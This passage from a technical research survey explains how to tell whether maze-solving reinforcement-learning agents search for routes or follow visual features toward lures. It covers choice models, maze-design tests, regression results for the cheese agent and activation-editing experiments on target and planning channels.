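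These figures are for a very reliable agent. With the τ of 0.698 that Brown and Young fitted to their data, and the same saliencies, the agent would choose the star 57% of the time, the circle 24% and neither 18%. They also fitted a starting value of −0.372 for each entry of z, so untrained agents are slightly disinclined to pursue any object.

The method accounts for the effects of earlier goals in a simple way. When the goal changes, training continues from the existing z until the new goal also has a value of 1/τ. Suppose that the agent trained on yellow stars now trains on red stars, with τ again at 0.2. The red star already has a value of 4, so training has to add only 1, which it divides between red and star in the ratio 1 to 4:

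| Training | Weight on yellow | Weight on red | Weight on star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow stars only | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Yellow stars, then red stars | 1 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Red stars only | 0 | 1 | 4 |

In the middle row, the agent remains attracted to yellow, becomes more attracted to stars, and gains much less attraction to red than it would have without the first stage. The yellow star is worth 5.8 and the red star 5, so the formula predicts that the agent would choose the yellow star about 69% of the time, even though its latest training was on red stars.

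The researchers trained another 190 agents with a distractor in the maze, an object that brought no reward. It was in effect a lure that the agent met during training. In the formula for how z changes, the distractor d adds a second term, so the direction becomes

(1 − p(g)) Sᵀφ(g) − p(d) Sᵀφ(d).

The more often the agent goes to the distractor, therefore, the more training reduces its attraction to the distractor's features. If the goal is a yellow star and the distractor is a red star, the agent at first reaches the goal, the distractor or nothing with equal probability. The first update then changes the weights on yellow, star and red in the ratio 2 to 4 to −1. The weight on star increases twice as much as the weight on yellow, whereas without the distractor it would increase four times as much. With the red star in the maze, the agent learns to rely less on shape and to avoid red.

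To measure how well the method predicts real choices, Brown and Young calculated a loss, which is 0 if the predicted shares of all three outcomes are exactly right. They fitted 57 numbers, shared by all 298 agents, and compared several versions:

| Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|
| All three outcomes are equally likely | 0.368 |
| Only the last training stage matters | 0.204 |
| Training on one feature doesn't affect others | 0.177 |
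| All stages matter, but not their order | 0.153 |
| Full method | 0.151 |
| Separate scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

The full method closes 79% of the gap between guessing and scores fitted after the fact. Using only the last stage gives a large loss, which confirms that earlier training matters. The table gives little evidence that the order of the stages also matters, because including order improves the loss by only 0.002, less than the cross-validation standard error of about 0.003. The researchers acknowledge that their method may not yet capture the order effects they saw.

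The method also worked for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. When fitted only to agents trained without distractors, it predicted the other agents' choices with a loss of 0.154. It was less accurate about which of two objects an agent preferred. It was right for 88% of pairs when time-outs were included, but for 79% when they were removed, so part of its success comes from predicting how often agents reach anything.

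The preference for shape is uneven in the fitted matrix. The diagonal entries of SSᵀ, which correspond to the 1 and 4 in the example, are 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for both the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Red's entry is larger than the diamond's but smaller than the cross's, which is consistent with the different preferences of the agents trained on red diamonds and red crosses.

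Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that the many related training histories serve a similar purpose to repeated runs. This is reasonable for averages over all the agents, where the quirks of single runs should largely cancel out, but less convincing for individual cases. The contrast between red crosses and red diamonds rests on one run each, and the average for crosses among agents trained on a single goal rests on three runs. Testing each agent in 27,600 episodes doesn't make up for this, because those episodes all test the result of the same training run.

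They also used only one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. The saliencies probably depend on all three, so a developer with a different agent would have to fit them again. The method assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. It could not represent an agent that goes to yellow stars and red circles but ignores red stars and yellow circles, because both pairs contain the same four features and so have the same total value.

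The scores also don't show how the agents found their way, because a searcher and a feature-follower with the same weights could produce the same scores.

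## Placing lures so that search and feature-following predict different routes

A searcher and a feature-follower make mostly the same moves when an object's path distance and straight-line distance rise and fall together. To tell the two agents apart, the developer has to build mazes in which an object is close by one measure and far by the other.

### A detour worked through

Suppose the agent stands at a junction. The goal, a yellow star, is six squares to its left along a straight corridor. A yellow circle is two squares to the agent's right, but the square in between is a wall. The only route to the circle starts with a step up and takes 14 steps. Let γ be 0.9 and w be (0.9, 0.1), so that the star is worth 1.0 and the circle 0.9.

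The searcher discounts each object's value by its path distance. The star comes to 0.9⁶ × 1.0 = 0.53 and the circle to 0.9¹⁴ × 0.9 = 0.21, so the searcher goes left. It would choose the circle only if the circle were worth more than about 2.3 times as much as the star (0.9⁶ / 0.9¹⁴).

The follower scores the neighboring squares by straight-line distance. The score F is 1.29 for the square to the right, 1.25 for the square to the left and 1.24 for the square above. So the follower tries to move right, is blocked by the wall, stays where it is and tries again. It does this whenever the circle is worth more than about 0.66 times as much as the star.

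| Circle's value relative to the star's | Searcher | Feature-follower |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.66 | Left, to the star | Left, to the star |
| Between 0.66 and 2.3 | Left, to the star | Pushes right, against the wall |
| Above 2.3 | Up, the long way to the circle | Pushes right, against the wall |

The layout can't distinguish the two rules if the circle hardly attracts the agent, because both then predict a walk to the star. A developer who doesn't yet know what the agent values can replace the circle behind the wall with a second yellow star. Two identical objects are worth the same to the agent whatever the weights are, so the ratio is 1 and the rules predict different routes.

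The ratio of 2.3 depends heavily on γ. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, it falls to 1.008, so a searcher would walk around the wall for a lure worth barely more than the goal. The agent's choice between the objects is then weak evidence of whether it searches. Whether it pushes against the wall is better evidence, because an exact searcher would not do that at any value of γ.

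Real agents usually pick each action at random from a set of probabilities, so even a follower will eventually drift away from the wall. The developer can avoid this noise by reading the probabilities directly. For an agent without memory, Mini and colleagues ran the network once with the agent in each open square and drew an arrow there. The arrow's horizontal component was the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and its vertical component was the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. In the layout above, an arrow at the junction that points into the wall would support feature-following. The matched control is the same maze without the circle. If the arrow still points right, the agent has a habit of going right that doesn't depend on the circle.

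### Five layouts

| Layout | Searcher | Feature-follower |
|---|---|---|
| Lure close in a straight line, far by path | Goes to the goal, or takes the long way to the lure | Pushes against the wall in front of the lure |
| Two identical lures at the same path distance, one closer in a straight line | Chooses each about equally often | Prefers the one that is closer in a straight line |
| Visible lure sealed behind walls | Ignores it | Goes to the walls around it |
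| Lure moves while the agent is on its way, but the best next step stays the same | Keeps going | Turns toward the lure's new position |
| Maze larger than any in training | Reaches objects behind walls, if its method works at that size | Reaches only objects with no wall in the way |

Getting stuck is a crude signal, since an incompetent agent gets stuck too. The layout with two identical lures avoids this. One yellow star might be eight squares down a straight corridor, and another four squares right and four squares up across an open room. Both are eight steps away, but the straight-line distances are 8 and 5.7. A follower heads across the room because F is 1.02 one square to the right and 0.99 one square down, and no wall stops it. A searcher has no reason to prefer either star. It might still break ties in a fixed way, such as always going right, so the developer should also test mirrored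 and rotated copies of the maze.

Like the displayed keys in the keys-and-chests game, a sealed lure is visible to the agent but unreachable, so the route predicted for a searcher doesn't depend on the lure's value or on γ. But training mazes seldom contain unreachable objects, so a network could compute good routes to reachable objects without having learned what to do about unreachable ones.

An agent without memory sees only the current image, so it should respond at once when a lure moves or disappears, whichever rule it uses. Telling the rules apart depends on where the lure moves. Suppose the agent is walking right along a corridor whose only exit is at the right-hand end, and the lure is above the corridor and to the right. If the developer moves the lure to the upper left, still reachable only through that exit, a searcher keeps going right and a follower turns back. If the developer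 instead leaves the lure in place, closes the right-hand exit and opens one on the left, the searcher turns back and the follower keeps going right.

*Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026) describes a navigation experiment with the same two kinds of change. In 15 of its 30 test episodes, the agent should switch routes after the change, and in the other 15 it should not. The second group identifies agents that switch after any change. The experiment also measures how long an agent keeps pursuing a target that is no longer valid. In a lure test, an agent that keeps walking to a lure's location after the lure has vanished must have stored a destination or a route, though it could have done so without comparing routes.

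Larger mazes are the hardest layout to interpret. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) reported that, among networks trained on small mazes, recurrent ones solved more large mazes than feedforward ones. Recurrent networks trained with 20 rounds of computation solved about half of the large mazes, and some solved more than 70% when they ran for five extra rounds. A feedforward agent can't run for longer, so it may fail in a large maze because its search runs out of layers. Its failure there is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't search in small mazes.

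Solving larger mazes shows that a network's method works at the new size, but the same network can fail after a change that looks much smaller. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested a recurrent network that takes a picture of a maze and marks the path from start to finish. The network had trained only on 9-by-9 mazes, yet with 3,000 rounds it solved every test maze up to 99 by 99. All its training mazes began in a dead end. When the start could have more than one open neighbor, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. A developer who wants to start an agent at a junction, as in the worked detour, should therefore check that it also started at junctions in training.

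### How the cheese agent chose at forks

The most detailed data on the two distances come from the agent that trained with cheese in the top-right five-by-five region. Mini and colleagues (TurnTrout's team) ran it once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They dropped the mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner never split, and those with the cheese in the training region. In the remaining 5,239, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, which is therefore the accuracy of always predicting "cheese".

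The researchers then looked for features of the maze that would predict the outcome better. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Of 11 measurements, six beat the 71.4% baseline when used alone. Three of these kept the same sign in 2,000 random divisions of the data: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger. Together they predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of the mazes held out from the fitting:

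| Measurements used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without steps from fork to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance from fork to cheese | 81.7% |
| Without straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |

In the regression, the number of steps to the cheese had a weight of −0.577, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese had a weight of −0.516. So if two mazes have the same number of steps to the cheese, the regression predicts that the agent is less likely to reach the cheese that is farther away in a straight line. This can't be because the cheese was out of view, since the agent sees the whole maze at every step.

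In an earlier account of the work, Mini and colleagues fitted the regression to 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 more. The results were similar, with 83.3% accuracy against a baseline of 69.1%. The account also shows how strongly the cheese's distance from the corner matters. In one maze, the agent went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner. In another, it did not go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner, even though that cheese was closer to the fork by both measures.

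The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance from the fork is weaker than for the other effects. Leaving it out lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 of the 5,239 mazes. Path distance and straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate. If path distance doesn't affect the agent in the simple way the regression assumes, straight-line distance could capture the rest of its effect. The 2,000 divisions reuse the same mazes, so they are not independent confirmations, although the researchers say their conclusions also held in a second set of 10,000 mazes. The paper also lists the weight for straight-line distance as +0.523 in a regression on all six measurements, which conflicts with its statement that the sign never changed. The most likely reason is a missing minus sign. Mini and colleagues have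 "strong confidence" that path distance influences the agent and are more cautious about straight-line distance.

They repeated the regression for 13 networks that had trained with cheese regions of different sizes, using about 550 mazes for each. Every network was less likely to reach the cheese when it was more steps away. The weight on straight-line distance from the fork was negative for nine networks, zero for three and positive for one. Their method sets small weights to exactly zero, so the zeros may only mean that 550 mazes were too few to detect an effect. Even so, a developer can't assume that every maze agent responds to straight-line distance.

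If the effect of straight-line distance is real, it is evidence against the agent being a pure path-based searcher, whose choices shouldn't depend on that distance. Such a searcher should also take the cheese more often when the corner is farther from the fork, but the number of steps from the fork to the corner predicted the outcome no better than the baseline.

The same data count against a pure feature-follower, which ignores walls and so should not respond to the number of steps, except by getting stuck more often. A mixture fits better than either. Suppose an agent's discount for each object is partly based on path distance and partly on straight-line distance:

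(1 − m)γ^d + mγ^e

In the worked detour, the star is six squares away by both measures, so its discounted value is 0.53 whatever m is. The circle's discounted value rises from 0.21 when m is 0 to 0.73 when m is 1, and it passes the star's when m is about 0.62. An agent with m = 0.7 would choose the circle because it looks close, but could still use search to find the 14-step route and walk it without touching the wall.

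The regression can't detect this kind of search because it predicts only whether the agent reached the cheese. The two distances are correlated in random mazes, so to isolate the effect of straight-line distance, the developer should instead build pairs of mazes that differ only in the straight-line distance to the cheese.

### Mazes without loops

A maze without loops, like the cheese agent's, has only one direct route to each object, so an agent can take that route without having compared it with others.

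A method called dead-end filling finds such routes without comparing them. It blocks every square that has only one open neighbor, except the start and the finish, and repeats this until none are left. Only the correct path remains if the maze has no loops. The method never removes a loop, because each square in it has at least two open neighbors.

Knutson and colleagues found that their recurrent network behaves much like this. When they added loops to the mazes, its accuracy dropped sharply, and extra computation did not help. Its wrong answers often still contained the loops. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including the mistakes. But the network also got mazes with more open starts wrong, and dead-end filling would have solved those. This network draws a path rather than walking it, but an agent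 could use a similar procedure to choose its steps.

The developer can also open a wall so that the same object has a long route and a short one that starts by leading away from it. An agent that searches takes the short route, or the long one if the developer closes the short one. An agent that follows features heads for the object in both cases. Bush and colleagues used levels with a short and a long path when they altered their Sokoban agent's internal plans. The grids in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* range from open space to mazes without loops, so a developer could use them to see whether an agent's behavior changes as alternative routes disappear.

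An agent that has never seen a loop might fail this test only because loops are unfamiliar. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on small mazes in which each wall had a 1% chance of being open, which put a loop in about 15% of the mazes. These networks were much more accurate on mazes with loops, but they were worse at solving larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer match their behavior to a known method. A developer who retrains an agent with loops is therefore testing a different agent, which may find its way differently.

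### Detours the network has stored

An agent could also pass the detour test in the worked example by habit. If training taught it to go up whenever there is a wall on its right and an opening above, it would take the first step toward the circle without computing a route.

*Causal Knowledge Transfer for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) describes agents that use stored detours. An agent first learns to reach its goal in a grid without barriers. The researchers then add walls and U-shaped obstacles, and give the agent a list of recovery moves recorded by another agent. When the agent hits an obstacle, it looks up a sequence of moves and follows it. It can therefore get around barriers it never trained with, but only after running into them. A searcher that can see a barrier turns before touching it, so the developer should record collisions as well as arrivals.

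To distinguish stored habits from search, the developer can build two mazes that look the same near the agent. In both, one passage leads up from the junction and another leads down, and each appears to go around to the circle. The upper passage is blocked ten squares away in the first maze, and the lower passage is blocked ten squares away in the second. A rule that responds only to nearby walls makes the same first move in both mazes, while a searcher goes down in the first and up in the second. A network could in principle store responses to distant walls too, but ten walls that can each be open or closed make 1,024 combinations, and each additional wall doubles the number.

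A network trained on shortest routes may not learn a general way of finding them. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on paths through grids. A model that learned to predict steps in random walks formed a map-like representation of the grid. Models trained to produce shortest paths instead learned a method that kept relying on the directions given in the input. Training one of these models further on exploratory data improved its generalization but did not change its method.

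Detours of increasing length can show how far a learned method reaches. Malek, Choukrani and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-BabyBench*, gave language models the coordinates of every object in a grid and asked for a complete list of moves to a target. They defined the detour as the number of moves needed beyond those for an empty grid. A recent version of the benchmark covers several models that stronger ones have since replaced:

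| Moves added by the detour | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 99% | 88% |
| 4–8 | 69% | 69% |
| 9–16 | 17% | 39% |
| 17 or more | 5% | 29% |

Claude's written reasoning suggests why its success fell so steeply. It proposed an L-shaped route, checked the list of objects for obstacles, and shifted the route by a row or column if it found any. It kept no record of the routes it had ruled out. When no L-shaped route was clear, it sometimes committed to one it had not fully checked. Malek and colleagues base this description on one response they read in full and others they checked with a model's help.

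Claude was searching by the definition used here, because it compared possible routes before it acted, but it considered only routes of one shape. A sharp drop in success on long detours therefore doesn't prove that an agent follows features.

Longer detours also tend to require longer plans, and Malek and colleagues note that their results do not separate the two. A developer can separate them by keeping the path distance at 14 and comparing the circle behind the wall with one that is seven squares right and seven squares up across an open room. If the agent reaches only the second circle, it fails on the first because of the detour rather than the number of steps.

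### Searchers with faulty maps

A searcher that fails to detect the wall in the worked detour calculates that the circle is two steps away, so it pushes right, as a feature-follower does. The developer can make the wall easier to see without moving anything, for example by increasing its contrast with the floor. A searcher that had missed the wall should now walk around it or go to the star, while a feature-follower should keep pushing.

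For an agent that sees only part of the maze, the developer has to calculate the route that search predicts from what the agent has seen so far, because a step into an unexplored dead end may be the best move given that information. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, scored moves this way in a five-by-five grid where a language-model agent could see only the four neighboring squares. They counted every square the agent had not yet seen as open.

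An agent may also have an outdated map. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MemTransfer*, tested this in a simulated warehouse, where a vision-language model chose a robot's moves from camera images. The model's weights stayed fixed, and the researchers gave it different kinds of records of earlier trips. They then blocked a passage that appeared in at least one of those trips, always leaving another way to the target. Success fell with every kind of record they tested:

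| Record of earlier trips | Success, route open | Success, route blocked | Runs that tried the blocked square | Success among those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, recent steps only | 22% | 10% | 65% | 12% |
| Actions and selected images | 48% | 28% | 71% | 31% |
| Written summary | 44% | 17% | 80% | 15% |
| General navigation advice | 17% | 4% | 59% | 6% |
| Matching stretch of an earlier trip | 66% | 37% | 63% | 30% |

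Outdated records alone don't explain the attempts to enter the blocked square, because the agent without any record tried it in 65% of runs, more often than two of the agents with records. A single collision is therefore weak evidence of what the agent remembers or how it chooses its route, and the developer should look at what it does next. An agent that can remember the collision and search for routes should add the obstacle to its map and try another way. Tang and colleagues measured only whether the agent finished the task, so a low success rate could mean that it kept pushing, or that it turned around and got lost.

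Repeatedly pushing against an object can look like feature-following but come from a faulty plan. In one of the grids used by Malek and colleagues, nine of Kimi K2.5's 23 moves were attempts to step into a square occupied by a gray ball. The model wrote the whole list of moves in advance and received no feedback while the program carried it out. Asking for one move at a time and reporting each collision would show whether the model changes its route.

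Correcting the map might not be enough, because an agent can have accurate distances and still choose the wrong step. Luo and colleagues fitted a simple formula that estimates, from a language model's internal activity, how far from the goal each possible move would leave it. The formula identified the best move even in many states where a known obstacle made a detour necessary. Yet in 34% to 58% of the states tested, depending on the model, the formula was right and the model preferred a worse move. An agent that walks into a wall it has already seen may therefore have the correct path distance in its network and fail to use it.

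## Checking inside the network what the lure changes

An agent may not use all the information in its network, so to learn how a lure affects the agent, a developer has to change the network's internal activity and see whether the agent's moves change too.

The developer wants to know whether the agent that walks to the yellow circle has the same target representation active as it does for the yellow star. A target representation is internal activity that depends on where a possible target is and affects where the agent goes. The developer also wants to know whether altering this activity makes the network compute a new route. The two answers can differ. A feature-follower might detect stars and circles with the same yellow detector, then step straight toward whatever it detects. A searcher might detect them in separate parts of the network but compute a route to either.

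### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The cheese agent's network processes each image in layers. Each layer outputs a stack of grids called channels, and each number in a grid is an activation. One layer about halfway through has 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations. When Mini and colleagues placed the cheese in different parts of a maze, they saw high activations move with it in 11 of these channels.

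They then ran the network on one maze but replaced the values in the 11 channels with values recorded in another maze. If these channels carry only the cheese's location, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference, while values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were there. The researchers checked the agent's most likely action in 200 mazes at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The swap changed that action in 40% of the mazes when the cheese's location differed and in 11% when it was the same.

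The gap of 29 percentage points has a margin of error of about 8, so chance can't explain it. The 40% may understate how much the channels matter, because the same step at a fork often leads toward two different cheese locations. A developer could estimate the highest percentage to expect by moving the real cheese to the same places and counting how often the action changes.

The 11% shows that the channels carry some other information too, or that mixing activity from two mazes disturbs the network. To check this, the researchers also swapped 11 randomly chosen channels. They measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

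| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese made a difference only for the cheese channels. The difference was small, and Mini and colleagues say the result is somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only location. An average over all squares may hide large changes at a few important ones.

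### Steering with one activation

In another experiment, the researchers set a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11, to +5.5, a value they had chosen by trying several on one maze. The agent often went to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation and ignored the real cheese.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and aimed the edit at each open square in turn. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to that square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are per-step scores, so an agent with a probability of 0.647 at every step would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time.

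The edit worked less well for squares farther from the path between the agent's starting point and the top-right corner, though it still made the agent more likely to reach them. The corner may have kept attracting the agent, or the agent may be worse at finding its way to places it seldom visited in training. But real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits did, so poor route-finding can't be the whole explanation. Mini and colleagues concluded that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

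These results are some evidence that changing the target produces a new route. The agent followed corridors to the edited location instead of getting stuck on the way. But the mazes had no loops, so this doesn't show that the network compared routes.

The cheese was also the intended goal in these experiments, and the corner was the lure. To study the lure, the researchers altered each maze so that a path reached higher into the corner, then subtracted the network's activity in the original maze from its activity in the altered one. Adding this difference to the network's activity while the agent was moving made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so.

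### Where the cheese is and whether to go there

A reader of the team's first account objected that channel 55 might only record where the cheese is. Editing it would then mislead the network about that location but leave the agent's drive to reach cheese unchanged. The team replied that any such drive must consist of simpler parts, and that a channel that signals to the rest of the network where to send the agent is one of them. They also suspected that different cheese channels make the agent more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions.

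In the formula V(x) = w·φ(x), the drive corresponds to the value V(x), while the location determines the distances d and e. If the developer changes only the location, the agent should go somewhere else, whereas changing only the value should make it choose differently between objects that stay where they are.

Another of the team's experiments favors the location reading. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity with and without the cheese present, and called the difference the cheese vector. At forks in 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to step toward the cheese. The effect was often the same as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

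Adding the vector had no effect. If the vector represented how much the cheese attracts the agent, doubling it should have made the agent pursue cheese more often, at least in mazes where its choice was uncertain. If it represented the cheese's location, doubling it need not change anything, because the location was already fully specified. The result isn't conclusive, because the attraction might already have been at its maximum.

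A more direct test would put a yellow star and a yellow circle in the same maze and exchange the activations at their positions. If the channel only marks that something is there, the activations should be about equal, and exchanging them should change nothing. If the channel encodes each object's value and the star's value is higher, the exchange should make the agent prefer the circle.

The developer could also use objects whose values are known, such as those that Brown and Young scored from their agents' choices. If a channel carries value, its activation at an object's position should rise with the object's score. A channel that records location should respond about equally to a favorite object and one that the agent ignores.

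How the network represents the lure affects how the developer describes the fault. If the network represents a yellow circle as a star, the agent has misidentified the object. If the network distinguishes the two but assigns value to both, the agent's target is broader than the developer intended.

### Where the wrong turn appears

Later work on the same network examined its last convolutional layer, much closer to the output. The researcher compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, which changed the first step toward the cheese from up to right. Across the two mazes and their rotations, the activations of channel 121 added up to more than 35 when the agent had to go up and to about 10 or less when it did not.

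Channel 73 did the same for steps to the right. The researcher selected mazes in which this channel was strongly active while the agent stood at the fork. When the cheese was in its training region, the agent went right in 98% of these mazes, always toward the cheese. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went right in 98%, but this led toward the cheese in only 33% and toward the corner in 65%.

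The last part of the network therefore responded to the channel in the same way in both cases, but the channel now often became active when the corner was on the right. The researcher suggested that many such components each push toward an action, and that the final layers add up the pushes. The remaining problem is to explain why earlier layers activate them for the corner.

To test whether channel 121 affects behavior, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent then found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This shows that the channel helps send the agent up. But the agent rarely needs to go up to reach that corner, so suppressing any upward signal might have helped. A fairer test would include mazes with the cheese in the upper left, to measure how much the same change lowers the success rate there.

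Direction channels can't show whether an agent searches. An agent that searches and one that follows a feature both have to turn what they compute into a move, so both may have a channel for "up".

### Choosing among several targets

A lure and a goal might also share channels without having the same value. In 2026, researchers analyzed an agent trained to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. They placed each of the four objects at the end of the same corridor and had the agent make the same moves each time. The same channels responded to all four objects, with nearly the same pattern over time but at different levels. In one layer, the average correlation between the patterns was 0.956.

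The researchers then put the agent in a maze with no locks and four arms, each containing one object. Unmodified, the agent took the blue key first in 93% of runs. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it took the green key first in 94%. When they subtracted 5.8, it took the red key first in 52%. The agent could still find its way, so these uniform changes had redirected it without destroying its competence.

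The researchers found a possible reason in how activations changed during an episode. Strongly negative activations marked the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit, and they rose toward zero as the agent collected the objects there. When the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms, the agent always went to the fourth. It avoided the zeroed arms even when they shuffled the objects.

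This activity seems to represent which places are worth visiting rather than where a particular object is. But a key disappears from the maze when the agent collects it, so the change during normal play could mean either that the place is no longer worth visiting or that the key is no longer there. The uniform shifts are also hard to interpret, because they create activity that the network may never produce on its own. Most of the results came from one saved version of one agent.

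In a lure test, the developer has to check both which channels the lure and the goal share and how strongly each object activates them. In this network, the gem and the blue key shared channels even though the agent strongly preferred the key.

### An internal lure

The nearest published experiment to an internal lure used a different kind of agent, one that receives a goal location but no reward. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied how such an agent explores mazes. Its network represents each place s by a list of numbers ψ(s), scaled so that the product ψ(s)·ψ(g) is 1 if s has the same representation as the goal g and −1 if it has the opposite one. They showed that, under an assumption about how well training has worked, the agent chooses actions to maximize the expected value of

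Σ γ^t ψ(s_t)·ψ(g),

where s_t is the place it reaches after t steps. The agent is therefore attracted to places that its network represents as similar to the goal, even if they are not on the way there.

The researchers tested this in a four-room maze by giving a patch of floor in one room the same representation as the goal. The agent visited that room much more often. Even when it reached the real goal, it often detoured into the patch. When they gave one room the opposite representation, the agent avoided the room and found other ways to the goal.

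The patch was a lure that shared no visible feature with the goal, and it attracted the agent because of its representation alone. The location objection is weaker here because the edited numbers enter directly into what the agent maximizes. But this agent was designed with an explicit goal representation, and a developer would have to find one in an ordinary maze agent. Bastankhah and colleagues were also studying how the agent gathers training data, so the agent may have learned the way to the patch through practice. The result therefore doesn't show that an already trained network would compute a new route.

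### What evidence of search looks like

The Sokoban agents provide much better evidence about routes. In levels with a short and a long route, the agent that Bush and colleagues studied normally took the short one. To change this, they wrote new moves into its plans, using what their classifiers had learned about them. On the short route, they added activity meaning the agent would never step there. On the long route, they added a direction at the first square only.

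The agent then usually took the long route, and in the examples they show, its internal plan contained the rest of that route. They did the same with routes for pushing a box. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random activity of about the same strength. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited:

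| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random activity | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random activity | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random edits sometimes worked too, perhaps because disturbing the activity along the short route was enough to make the agent avoid it. A developer who had run only the intended edit would have overestimated how much the edit's content mattered.

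Taufeeque and colleagues (ICLR 2026) traced how a similar network abandoned a plan. In one 20-by-20 level, the network extended a path backward from the target square. At a junction, it continued straight because the connections that extend a path straight ahead are stronger than those that turn it. The path hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. Negative activity from that second wall weakened the path as far back as the junction, where another path grew and met the one coming from the box.

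To confirm that the negative activity caused this, Taufeeque and colleagues made it positive at the second wall. The network kept the failed path and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated the change in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to fade. This prevented the fading in 85% of cases in channels that hold long-term plans and in 49% of cases in channels that hold short-term plans. They think the second figure is lower partly because negative activity in the short-term channels also has other uses.

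One of these uses is to choose between routes. When two routes for a box are equally good, the one with slightly stronger activity suppresses the other. After the researchers removed the connections responsible for this, both routes stayed active.

The network therefore represents possible routes, eliminates those that run into obstacles, and selects one of the rest. A feature-follower needs none of these mechanisms. The researchers also found the main components in four more networks trained with different seeds, so the components are not specific to one training run.

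But the network doesn't search the way the exact searcher does. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it two partly built paths to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. It chose the longer one. When the longer path was instead three squares short, it chose the shorter one. It seems to choose whichever path connects first, which in ordinary levels is usually the shortest. They also saw small changes, such as moving the agent one square, alter its plan for no apparent reason. An agent that takes a longer route than necessary may therefore still be searching.

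### The combined procedure

The experiments above each test part of what the developer wants to know about the yellow circle. The developer could combine them as follows:

1. **Find the target channels.** Move the yellow star around a set of mazes and look for channels whose activity moves with it. Confirm the choice in other mazes, because some channels will seem to follow the star by chance.
2. **Record the lure.** Put the star, the yellow circle and a blue circle in the same square of the same maze, one at a time. Also record the maze with that square empty.
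3. **Swap the activity.** In a maze with the star, replace the target channels with activity recorded when the yellow circle was in the same square, then with activity recorded when it was elsewhere. Repeat both swaps with the blue circle and with randomly chosen channels.
4. **Check the route.** Build the detour layout with the 14-step route around the wall, but leave out the circle. Write the circle's recorded activity into the target channels at its location behind the wall, and read the agent's action probabilities at the junction.

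In the recording step, the blue circle shows how much the channels respond to any object. If A is the activity in a channel at the object's position, the developer can calculate

(A(yellow circle) − A(blue circle)) / (A(star) − A(blue circle)).

Suppose a channel's activation is 4.0 for the star, 3.4 for the yellow circle and 0.4 for the blue circle. The ratio is then (3.4 − 0.4)/(4.0 − 0.4), or 0.83. A value near 1 means that the channel responds to the yellow circle much as it does to the star, and a value near 0 means that it responds much as it does to the blue circle. The developer should calculate the ratio for each channel separately, because an average could hide a channel that responds differently to the two yellow objects.

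When editing the network's activity, it is also better to insert recorded values than to choose a large number. In the agent that collected keys, most of the successful edits to a single position needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. Edits that large show what the network can do under unusual conditions, but not necessarily what it does when a lure is present.

The results would support different explanations:

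| Does the lure activate the star's target channels? | Effect of writing that activity in behind the wall | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Agent goes up and around | Shared target representation, with a route that takes walls into account |
| Yes | Agent pushes against the wall | Shared target representation, with feature-following |
| Yes | No change | Channels register the objects but do not direct the agent |
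| No | Not applicable | Any attraction to the lure works through other channels |

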